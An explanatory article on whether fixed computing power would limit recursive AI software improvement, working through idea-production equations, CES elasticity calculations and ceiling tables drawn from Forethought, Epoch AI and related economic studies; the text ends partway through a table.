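# Compute bottlenecks and the speed of recursive AI software improvement

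## The feedback loop and the compute objection

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems take over improving AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of computer chips stays the same. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines".

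The main objection is that AI research needs computing power ("compute") as well as researchers, because researchers find out what works by running experiments. On this view, if a company had a million artificial researchers but no extra chips, the researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Since 2023, forecasters have used this objection to calculate the maximum speed of software progress, as a multiple of today's pace.

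### Software progress and the uses of compute

"Software" here means nearly everything about an AI system except the hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson include the neural network's architecture, the training algorithm, methods for getting good data, fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" of prompts and tools around a finished model.

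Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by holding performance fixed and asking how much compute it takes to get there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. The paper defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability, so A rose 700-fold over those seven years.

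It is a crude measure, as they acknowledge, because it leaves out how well a model does on practical tasks, and because some algorithmic gains are larger in big models than in small ones. Eth and Davidson also argue that new abilities have mattered more than achieving old ones with less compute. But the two are partly interchangeable, because a company that needs less compute for a given model can train a bigger one instead, and companies usually do.

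AI development uses compute in three ways, and the argument depends on keeping them apart. *Training compute* is used for the final training run that produces a model. *Inference compute* runs finished models, whether they are answering customers or doing research. *Research compute*, denoted K below, is used for experiments, such as trial runs of a new architecture or small-scale comparisons of two training recipes. By most estimates, companies spend far more on experiments than on final runs. The same chips can often do all three jobs, so companies must choose how to divide them, and chips that are running artificial researchers are unavailable for the experiments those researchers propose.

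### The loop, step by step

If a company trained an AI system that could do every task its human researchers do, it could then run a great many copies on the same chips, because training a model takes vastly more compute than running one copy. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the compute for one frontier training run could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. The first such systems might get far less done than the number of copies suggests. If a copy had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

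The copies search for better algorithms. Suppose they find a method that halves the compute each copy needs. The company can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, or use the saved compute to build a more capable model and get better researchers instead of more. Either way, the next round of research has more cognitive labour (L, the thinking and coding done for research, by humans or AIs). That labour improves the software again, and the cycle repeats.

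None of this guarantees that progress accelerates, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one artificial researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months there are two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings last 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings last 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the whole infinite series would be over in eight months, though physical limits would end the process first. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling.

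AI could also speed up the design of chips and, with robots, their manufacture. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as separate feedback loops, mainly because their delays differ. Training a new model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a useful number of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. So if the software loop moves even moderately fast, it has to run mostly on existing chips.

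### The equation of idea production

Economists had a model for this kind of process long before anyone applied it to AI. It comes from Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed a way to describe how research effort and existing knowledge together produce new knowledge. With algorithmic efficiency as the knowledge, it reads:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The left-hand side is the improvement in A per unit of time. F(K, L) is research effort, some combination of research compute and cognitive labour, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

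The parallelisation exponent λ determines how strongly the pace responds to effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the pace, as one might expect if researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

The idea-difficulty exponent φ governs what past success does to present progress. Its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

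(dA/dt) / A = θ · A^(φ − 1) · F(K, L)^λ

With constant effort, the growth rate falls as A rises if φ is below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth is steady if φ equals 1 and accelerates if φ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates well below 1 for industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The historical studies they cite on AI software also suggest that past improvements alone do not sustain acceleration.

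Automating research makes L depend on A. In the simplest case, effort consists of labour alone and doubling A doubles the number of artificial researchers. (A measures the efficiency of training, while the number of researchers depends on the efficiency of running them; Eth and Davidson assume that the two improve at about the same rate.) A then enters the right-hand side twice, once through φ and once through the workforce, and growth accelerates whenever φ + λ exceeds 1. With λ = 1, the toy model's fizzling version corresponds to a φ of about −0.6 and its explosive version to a φ of about 0.4. The loop can therefore explode even if φ is well below 1 and ideas keep getting harder to find.

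When K is included, the condition for acceleration becomes φ + λ · ε > 1, where ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by one per cent. When labour is the only input, ε is 1. In these terms, the compute objection is that a shortage of compute makes extra labour less and less useful, so ε shrinks towards zero, the sum falls back towards φ, and acceleration stops.

How quickly ε shrinks depends on the form of F. Most of the literature uses the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which describes only how inputs combine at one moment. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this formula contains no feedback from accumulated ideas to later productivity, so a claim about explosions also needs the surrounding equation.

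### The objection

Professionals who train models tend to state the objection without algebra. Davidson gives a version of it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), as an exchange between a sceptic and an advocate. The sceptic argues that machine learning is empirical, so nobody can work out from first principles which ideas will succeed. Researchers have to test them, which requires chips. The sceptic adds that clever researchers will waste less compute, but only up to a point. The advocate concedes this and asks why progress shouldn't then continue at the high speed it has reached. The sceptic replies that later ideas need more tests than earlier ones, and that with a fixed stock of chips the number of tests per month does not grow. Progress would therefore slow down even after researchers had perfected their experiments.

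The historical evidence is ambiguous but gives the sceptic some support. All the measured progress in AI software took place while compute was growing fast. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that experimental compute and software progress have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, and notes that AI leads other software fields on both counts. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but grants that it does not show how far labour could replace them. Eth and Davidson raise the possibility, which counts against their own view, that researchers have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of compute. With hardware fixed there would be no new scales, and the difficulty of finding ideas might rise more steeply than the historical record suggests.

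Written out as a chain of premises, the objection looks like this:

1. *AI research needs both compute and cognitive labour.* Hardly anyone denies it outright, but some improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolding, need little compute. Measurements of how much AI assistance already speeds up AI research give one check, since they show how far extra thinking gets when the chips do not multiply along with it.
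2. *The two inputs are gross complements.* In economists' terms, their elasticity of substitution σ is below 1: when one input becomes one per cent dearer relative to the other, a producer who minimises costs shifts the ratio between them by less than one per cent. Estimates of σ exist for manufacturing and, more shakily, for AI companies.
3. *Compute is fixed in the short run.* The delays in chip-making make this a fair approximation if the loop runs over months, and a poor one if it takes years. There is also a question of what exactly is fixed. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments of a given kind, so it matters whether research is short of compute or short of experiments.
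4. *So the speed of software progress has a ceiling.* This is a matter of arithmetic once someone has chosen a CES formula and a value of σ. The doubtful part is whether a formula that economists fit to modest changes in inputs still holds when labour grows a thousandfold or a millionfold.
5. *So the loop fizzles.* Even granting a ceiling, one has to ask how high it is and how long progress could accelerate on the way up. A ceiling at twice today's speed and a ceiling at a hundred times today's speed are very different objections.

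The first premise is not enough without the second, which is easy to overlook. Suppose research effort equals the square root of K times L. Both inputs are indispensable, since there is no research without compute or without labour. Yet with K held at 1, a hundredfold increase in labour still raises effort tenfold, a ten-thousandfold increase raises it a hundredfold, and there is no limit. This is the borderline case, σ = 1. Fixed compute puts a hard cap on what labour can do only when σ is below 1.

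### Where the argument came from

Davidson (2023) brought the compute bottleneck into the formal models, though he did not think it decisive. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced a draft report on how quickly AI would go from substantial economic usefulness to doing all cognitive work. The underlying model treats research as a set of tasks in which progress on one only partly makes up for lack of progress on another, and AI gradually takes over the cognitive ones. Some tasks in the wider economy always need machines and equipment. Davidson treated physical compute for experiments as the equivalent in software research, and noted that a limited supply could hold progress back.

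The report also contains early ceiling calculations of the kind that later became central, though for other parts of the economy. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited artificial workers, with no additional capital, would raise GDP about sixfold (a footnote in the full *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold) and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. He still expected superintelligence less than a year after human-level AI, because he thought human-level systems would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

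Two years later the question was in dispute. In March 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, where a value above one means acceleration. Their best guess was between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. That is a large concession, because the revised range includes values below one. Epoch AI's post, from early 2025, was mostly about whether AI would create more value by automating research or ordinary jobs. In one section, however, Epoch AI took a figure for σ from American manufacturing and argued that complementarity of that strength would stop a software-only acceleration early. It said in the same passage that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

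Epoch AI concluded that a software-driven explosion should be considered unlikely by default. Davidson's reply, the Forethought note of April 2025, concluded that compute would probably not limit an explosion until its late stages. The positions are closer than these conclusions suggest. Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. An explosion here means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) within a year and without new hardware. He also wasn't sure he disagreed with Epoch AI's overall conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about how much an elasticity estimated for factories should count as evidence about AI laboratories.

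In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimated the elasticity directly from data on four AI companies. One specification implied that the inputs were substitutes, and another implied that they were complements. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still described those findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published the following month, presents a model that omits experimental compute and leaves it to future research.

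## The CES formula and the maximum-speed calculation

To calculate a ceiling on software progress, forecasters need a rule for how far extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. They use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula from the economics of production, where K usually means machinery and L means workers. The formula has two parameters, and the more important one is a version of σ, the elasticity of substitution.

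### Relative prices and the elasticity

The elasticity, σ, describes how a buyer responds to prices. Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on research compute and on researchers, and the price of compute then halves while wages stay the same. The laboratory will multiply its compute per researcher by 2^σ. At σ = 1 it uses twice as much, so it still spends a dollar on compute for every dollar on researchers. At σ = 0.5 it uses only 41 per cent more, and its spending on compute falls to 71 cents for every dollar on researchers. At σ = 2 it uses four times as much, and its spending on compute rises to two dollars for every dollar on researchers.

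One way to tell complements from substitutes is to watch an input's share of the budget as the input gets cheaper. The share falls for complements and rises for substitutes. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give two examples from economic history. When food was scarce, people spent a larger share of their incomes on it because other goods are a poor replacement for food. When factories made industrial goods plentiful, people spent a larger share of their incomes on them because they could easily replace handmade goods.

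Inputs that are gross complements can still partly substitute for each other. A laboratory with σ = 0.5 changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change, but not enough to keep each input's share of spending constant.

### The formula and its special cases

With research compute K and cognitive labour L, the formula for research effort is:

F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ expresses the elasticity in a form that is easier to calculate with:

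ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equivalently σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = −1, and an elasticity of 0.8 to ρ = −0.25. The figure of 0.7 that Epoch AI took from American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4.

F is a kind of average. To compute it, raise each input to the power ρ, take the weighted average of the results, and then undo the power. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, trace the formula to the mathematical theory of means, from which Robert Solow brought it into economics in 1956. Some familiar averages turn up as special cases:

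| ρ | σ | Usual name | Research effort F |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 | Perfect complements | The smaller of K and L |
| −1 | 0.5 | (Gross complements) | Harmonic mean of K and L |
| 0 | 1 | Cobb-Douglas | K^α · L^(1−α), a geometric mean |
| 1 | ∞ | Perfect substitutes | αK + (1 − α)L, an ordinary average |

Left and right shoes are perfect complements, since extra left shoes are useless without matching right shoes. With perfect substitutes, the inputs add up, and a laboratory could do research with no compute. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because the exponent would be 1/0, but F approaches the Cobb-Douglas expression as ρ approaches zero from either side. The earlier example, where effort equals √(KL), is the Cobb-Douglas case with α = 0.5.

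The inputs are gross complements when ρ is negative and gross substitutes when it is positive. Trammell and Korinek write in their September 2025 revision that labour and capital are currently at least weakly gross complements in the economy as a whole, and that the scarcer input limits output. Whether research compute and cognitive labour behave the same way is an empirical question.

### Spending on compute and on labour

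The formula also predicts how a laboratory that minimises its costs will divide its budget between the two inputs. The last dollar spent on each will add the same amount of research effort. Otherwise the laboratory could move a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money.

Let r be the price of a unit of compute and w the price of a unit of labour. Differentiating the formula shows that one more unit of compute raises F by αK^(ρ−1) · F^(1−ρ), and one more unit of labour raises it by (1 − α)L^(ρ−1) · F^(1−ρ). At the lowest cost, the ratio of these gains equals the ratio of the prices:

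r/w = α/(1 − α) · (K/L)^(ρ−1)

Multiplying both sides by K/L turns the prices into spending:

rK/(wL) = α/(1 − α) · (K/L)^ρ

Whitfill and Wu start from the same condition for lowest cost. They take logarithms and rearrange it to get the equation they fit to data from AI companies.

The right-hand side contains no prices, so we can work out what a given ρ implies for spending from changes in the quantities of compute and labour. Take α = 0.5 and suppose that compute per unit of labour grows a thousandfold. With Cobb-Douglas, the laboratory still spends a dollar on compute for each dollar on labour. With ρ = −0.2 it spends 25 cents on compute per dollar on labour, with ρ = −0.4 only 6 cents, and with ρ = +0.4 about 16 dollars. These predictions differ enough to test against the budgets of real companies.

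The same ratio gives labour's share of total spending, which is (1 − α)L^ρ divided by αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ. This share is also the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by one per cent, which is the ε in the condition for accelerating progress, φ + λ · ε > 1. When the inputs are complements, a large increase in L relative to K therefore reduces both labour's share of spending and the effect of further labour growth on research effort.

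### The ceiling

Now fix research compute at K = 1, and let L = 1 stand for today's labour, so that F is also 1 today. Then let labour grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as L gets larger. At ρ = −0.4, for instance, a thousand times today's labour gives an L^ρ of 0.063. As L goes to infinity the labour term vanishes, and only the compute term is left:

maximum of F = α^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the abundant input contributes almost nothing to the sum. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, is also negative, so a smaller sum means more research effort. Abundant labour can shrink its own term towards zero but not the compute term, so the sum never falls below α. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no such floor and no maximum.

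The case ρ = −1 with α = 0.5 has a simple interpretation. Suppose that researchers spend half of each project thinking and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If thinking took no time, the pace would double, which matches the formula's maximum of 0.5^(1/−1) = 2. For the maximum to exceed 2, extra labour must also reduce the waiting. Davidson thinks abundant labour could do this by, for example, designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale and stopping them early. Values of ρ between −1 and 0 describe research in which labour can reduce the waiting substantially, but never enough to remove the limit.

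Davidson's Forethought note gives the maximum speed for several values of ρ, with α = 0.5. The middle column below shows his figures, except in the row for ρ = −0.4, which he discusses separately and rounds to 6. The columns on either side apply the same formula to other values of α.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling at α = 1/3 | Ceiling at α = 1/2 | Ceiling at α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
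| −0.5 | 0.67 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 1,516 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Each entry is a multiple of today's pace. If software improves about 2.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, algorithmic efficiency doubles roughly every nine months. At 5.7 times that pace it would double in about seven weeks, and at 32 times in about nine days. The multiples apply to software at its present level, because later doublings would take longer if ideas get harder to find.

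The ceiling rises very steeply as ρ approaches zero, because ρ is in the denominator of an exponent. With α = 0.5, an elasticity σ of 0.7 gives a ceiling of 5, 0.8 gives 16, and 0.9 gives 512. Measuring σ to within 0.1 would be good precision in economics, but here an error of that size can be the difference between a modest speed-up and an enormous one. Davidson had heard that economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

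Someone who is confident about the maximum speed M can also solve the formula for ρ, which gives ρ = ln α / ln M. At α = 0.5, a maximum of 10 implies a ρ of −0.3, and a maximum of 30 implies about −0.2. Davidson partly reasons this way, from a judgement about how fast AI research could go to a judgement about ρ.

If K is kept in the formula, the ceiling is α^(1/ρ) · K, which is proportional to research compute. A company would double its ceiling by doubling its experimental chips, but would halve the ceiling if it moved half of those chips to running artificial researchers. The usual calculation assumes that the artificial researchers run on other chips.

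It also treats labour as a single quantity. In Davidson's reading, the ceiling holds no matter how many artificial researchers there are, how clever they are or how fast they think. That reading requires converting greater cleverness and speed into an equivalent number of today's researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects to measuring research labour this way. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

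### Why α has to describe today

Judging by the table, α matters a good deal, although Davidson describes it as less important for his purposes than ρ. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is about 16 if compute has a weight of one third, and 2.8 if it has a weight of two thirds. Two people who agree on the elasticity could therefore still disagree widely about how much artificial researchers would speed up progress.

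Forecasters cannot choose α freely, though, because compute and labour have no common unit. The same α means something different if compute is counted in thousands of chips rather than in single chips. Economists therefore normalise the formula by measuring every quantity as a multiple of its value at some baseline. Klump and colleagues describe this as fixing baseline values for output, the inputs and the shares that the inputs receive. *Factor-Biased Efficiency Gains from Exporting* (2024), which applies normalisation to Colombian data, gives three advantages: the choice of units stops mattering, the weights can be read as shares of spending at the baseline, and all the weights depend only on observable data and a single unknown parameter.

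The maximum-speed calculation sets today's K and L to 1, so the spending ratio reduces to α/(1 − α). If companies minimise their costs, α is therefore compute's share of today's research spending. For a laboratory that spends 60 cents of each research dollar on compute, α is 0.6, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 is 3.6. Davidson's choice of α = 0.5 implies that one per cent more compute and one per cent more labour would help equally at present.

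An example shows what goes wrong without this step. If α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 as before, but today's laboratories have K = 1 and L = 1,000 in the units of the formula, research effort is already 4.9. The ceiling is still 5.7, so unlimited labour would speed up research by only 17 per cent. The maximum speed-up therefore depends on the starting point as well as the parameters. Compute takes 94 per cent of research spending in this example, and 0.94 raised to the power 1/ρ is about 1.17, the same 17 per cent gain. In general, the maximum speed is compute's current share of spending raised to the power 1/ρ.

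Company accounts are a good guide to that share only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. If a company cannot get enough chips, an extra chip is worth more to it than the price it pays. Its accounts then understate the weight of compute, and a speed ceiling based on them will be too high.

A low α allows a large speed-up from artificial researchers, but it also implies that even unlimited compute would do rather little for today's laboratories. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so unlimited compute with today's labour can speed up research by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4 and α = 1/3, unlimited labour could speed up research 16-fold, but unlimited compute could speed it up only 2.8-fold.

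Davidson mentions that α can also be read as the fraction of tasks that one input performs rather than the other. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds a model on tasks and reaches a different ceiling. In this model, AI can do some research tasks and not others, and the scarce input is human researchers, whose number stays fixed. (Compute here means inference compute for running artificial researchers.) If AI cannot do a share m of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research output above m^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the humans would produce alone. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the ceiling is 5.9 times if humans are needed for half of the tasks and about 370 times if they are needed for a tenth.

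The ordinary CES ceiling for a weight of one half and the same σ is only 3.0. Tadepalli's ceiling is twice as high because the researchers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining half, which doubles the number of people on each of those tasks. His ceiling also rises over time as AI learns to do more tasks. In Davidson's calculation α is fixed, so only more compute can raise the ceiling.

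### From research effort to pace

The CES formula gives F, but forecasters care about the pace of progress, which depends on F^λ in the idea production equation. The parallelisation exponent λ falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu also distinguish F from the pace of progress. Davidson applies the CES formula directly to the pace, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1.

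If ρ describes how the inputs combine into research effort, then one has to raise the ceiling to the power λ to get a maximum speed:

maximum speed = α^(λ/ρ)

At λ = 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on effort becomes a ceiling of 5.7 on pace, the same as for ρ = −0.4 with no duplication. Only the ratio of λ to ρ affects the maximum, so halving λ lowers it as much as doubling the size of ρ. Someone who thinks compute and labour are only weakly complementary can therefore still get a low maximum speed if they also think that researchers working in parallel mostly duplicate each other's work.

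This conversion assumes that duplication reduces the value of all research effort. It may instead reduce only the value of labour, so that a million researchers produce as many distinct ideas as a thousand would without duplication. λ should then be applied inside the formula, to L alone. The ceiling stays at 32 times today's pace, because effective labour can still grow without limit as researchers are added, but the pace rises towards it more slowly. With a thousand times today's labour, α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and λ = 0.5, the pace would be 4.2 times today's if λ applied to labour alone and 3.2 times if it applied to everything. Without duplication, it would be about 10 times today's.

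### The slow approach to the ceiling

No company will have unlimited labour, so the speed at finite amounts of labour may matter more than the maximum. The following figures assume α = 0.5, λ = 1 and no change in compute.

| Labour, as a multiple of today's | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
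| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 15 | 36 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no limit |

The stronger the complementarity, the less extra labour research needs to get close to its maximum speed. At ρ = −0.4, it takes about 17 times today's labour to reach half of the maximum, and about 2,600 times to reach nine tenths. At ρ = −0.2, half of the maximum takes about 14,000 times today's labour, and nine tenths takes more than 200 million times. At ρ = −0.1, even half of the maximum would take nearly 300 billion times today's labour, which is out of reach in practice. The maximum in that case is 1,024, but complementarity slows research so long before then that a laboratory with a million times today's labour would work at only about a tenth of it.

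Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In the Forethought note, he writes that the formula's predictions within this range do not differ significantly until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. From this he draws one of his main conclusions, that compute bottlenecks would not have much effect in the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

The figures do not support a threshold that high. With a thousand times today's labour, research goes about 10 times as fast as today at ρ = −0.2 and about 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. These two speeds differ by a factor of two when labour has grown a little over 200-fold, and by a factor of 16 at 100,000-fold. Leaving out the extreme case of ρ = 0 narrows the gap, but the speeds at −0.2 and −0.1 still differ by a factor of 1.7 at a thousandfold and 3.3 at 100,000-fold. Gaps of this size are easy to overlook on a logarithmic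 chart that covers many orders of magnitude.

Davidson also puts the point more cautiously, saying that the choice of ρ within this range makes no big difference while total cognitive labour is between 10 and 1,000 times the human contribution. He is right at the lower end, where the speeds of 2.8 and 3.2 are nearly the same. The threefold gap at the upper end may not matter much for whether AI research would become dramatically faster, because it would in either case, but it matters more for estimating how many months a given amount of progress would take.

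A feedback loop also depends less on the speed at a given moment than on how much the next improvement adds to it. Under Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.5, one per cent more labour always adds 0.5 per cent to research effort. At ρ = −0.2, it adds 0.39 per cent once labour has grown tenfold, 0.20 per cent after a thousandfold increase and 0.09 per cent after a 100,000-fold increase. The feedback therefore weakens from the start, even while the two formulas still give similar speeds.

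## What a speed ceiling implies for accelerating progress

Whether a compute limit on the speed of AI research rules out an intelligence explosion depends on how the term is defined. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time, while Davidson means a 100,000-fold gain within a year. In principle, software progress could meet either definition without meeting the other.

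The table shows which of four easily confused conclusions follow if the stock of chips is fixed and σ is below 1.

| Conclusion | Meaning | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has a cap | No amount of labour could make software improve faster than a fixed multiple of today's percentage rate | Yes, if φ is 1 or less |
| Acceleration ends | As better software produces more researchers, the percentage rate does not rise without limit | Yes, if φ is 1 or less |
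| The total has a cap | Algorithmic efficiency never exceeds some level | No |
| There is no burst | Software never improves a great deal in a short time | No; it depends on the height of the ceiling and on φ |

Progress can stop accelerating even without a cap on its pace. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), there is no cap, but the feedback loop can still slow down because better software may not supply extra labour quickly enough.

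The CES formula does not limit total progress. Researchers working at the maximum speed keep finding improvements. If φ is below 1, the percentage gains shrink over time, but A still grows without limit. Any limit on the total must come from outside the formula, and Cunningham and colleagues describe some candidates. Some algorithms are close to a natural limit. For example, code that is already 50 per cent efficient can become at most twice as efficient. AI may also be able to improve only part of the process. If training has two necessary steps that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them need almost no compute, training as a whole becomes at most twice as efficient.

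Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates that software efficiency could reach between a million and 10^16 times its level at full automation before hitting its limits. Davidson and Houlden say this range involves a fair amount of guesswork. Even the lower end would allow the 100,000-fold gain in Davidson's definition.

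### The conditions for explosive growth

Whitfill and Wu work out when A grows explosively if the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. In their model, research labour is the sum of human researchers and AI copies:

L = H + A · K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs when A is 1. As A rises, humans become a negligible part of the total, so L grows in proportion to A. The effect on progress then depends on how research effort, F, changes with L.

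If σ is below 1, F levels off at its maximum. In the idea production equation, dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ, only A can still grow, so dA/dt becomes proportional to A^φ.

If σ equals 1, F is K^α · L^(1−α). Since K is fixed and L is proportional to A, dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ + (1−α)λ).

If σ is above 1, the labour term in the CES formula keeps growing until the compute term hardly matters. F is then proportional to L, and dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ + λ).

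So dA/dt is always proportional to A^n for some n. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(n−1), so it rises as software improves if n is above 1. A would then reach infinity in a finite time, as in the explosive version of Eth and Davidson's toy model.

| Elasticity | Labour's share of research effort in the long run | Explosive growth if |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | 0 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | 1 − α | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
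| σ above 1 | 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

These conditions come from setting ε (the percentage rise in effort when labour rises by one per cent) to its long-run value in the earlier condition φ + λ · ε > 1.

When σ is below 1, the condition for an explosion does not involve labour. If φ is above 1, each discovery makes the next percentage improvement easier, and a fixed team of human researchers with a fixed number of chips would be enough for an explosion. AI would make the explosion happen sooner but would not cause it. Whitfill and Wu consider this "fairly implausible". The historical record is also evidence against it, because software efficiency has risen at a fairly steady rate while AI companies rapidly added staff and chips. If φ were above 1, the rate should have gone up even without those additions.

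The conditions change abruptly at σ = 1, but the exact value of σ matters less than this suggests. With α = 0.5, an elasticity of 0.99 puts the ceiling on research effort at 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) times today's level. Other limits would stop software progress long before that. The conditions describe what happens eventually, so a forecaster who cares about the next five years can learn little from knowing which side of 1 the elasticity falls on.

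Even if n is above 1 in such an equation, real software may not follow the curve to infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that researchers have usually assumed that dA/dt is a power of A, which leaves out an intermediate case. If dA/dt equals A · log A, the growth rate rises forever, yet A is finite at every date. He also argues that A can reach infinity in finite time only if the *generation time*, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, shrinks towards zero. If every new generation needed three months of training, progress could accelerate without limit but could never reach infinity by a particular date. This restriction applies however well labour substitutes for compute.

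### How long progress takes at the ceiling

Whether a ceiling rules out a burst is a matter of numbers, so it helps to work through an example. Suppose that:

- The stock of research chips is fixed.
- AI labour becomes so abundant that research runs at its maximum speed from the first day.
- Algorithmic efficiency is growing threefold a year at the start. This is the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use in their own calibration, and it is slightly faster than their GPT-2 comparison implies.
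- 1 − φ is 0.4, so each tenfold gain in efficiency makes the next percentage improvement about 2.5 times as hard.
- Software does not approach any physical limit, and retraining models takes no time.

Let M be the maximum speed as a multiple of today's pace. The growth rate is then M · ln 3 when A is 1, and it falls in proportion to A^(−0.4) as A rises. Adding up the time for each small improvement gives the time to reach a level A, in years:

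t = (A^0.4 − 1) / (0.4 · M · ln 3)

The table uses maximum speeds of 6 and 32, which follow from ρ = −0.4 and ρ = −0.2 respectively in Davidson's calculation. The last column shows how long the same gains would take if the trend of threefold a year continued.

| Gain in efficiency | Maximum speed 6 | Maximum speed 32 | Trend of 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 7 months | 1.3 months | 2.1 years |
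| 100x | 2.0 years | 4.5 months | 4.2 years |
| 1,000x | 5.6 years | 1.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10,000x | 15 years | 2.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 100,000x | 38 years | 7.0 years | 10.5 years |

In the first year, software improves about 25-fold under the lower ceiling and 880-fold under the higher one, compared with threefold a year today. But progress accelerates only on the first day, when the growth rate jumps to its maximum. After that, the rate falls continuously.

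Under the lower ceiling, a 10,000-fold gain takes longer than it would if the present trend continued, even though the company has unlimited artificial researchers. This is because companies have kept up the present trend by adding chips and staff every year, while in the example the chips are fixed and extra labour no longer helps.

A higher ceiling makes the burst larger but barely longer. The growth rate returns to today's level once A^0.4 equals M, which takes 1.9 years at a maximum speed of 6 and 2.2 years at 32, and would take less than 2.3 years however high the maximum. By then, software has improved about 88-fold at a maximum speed of 6 and about 5,800-fold at 32.

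The early figures in the table are much more reliable than the later ones. The next table varies how quickly ideas get harder to find, with the maximum speed fixed at 6.

| 1 − φ | Time to 10x | Time to 100,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no harder) | 4 months | 1.7 years |
| 0.2 | 5 months | 6.8 years |
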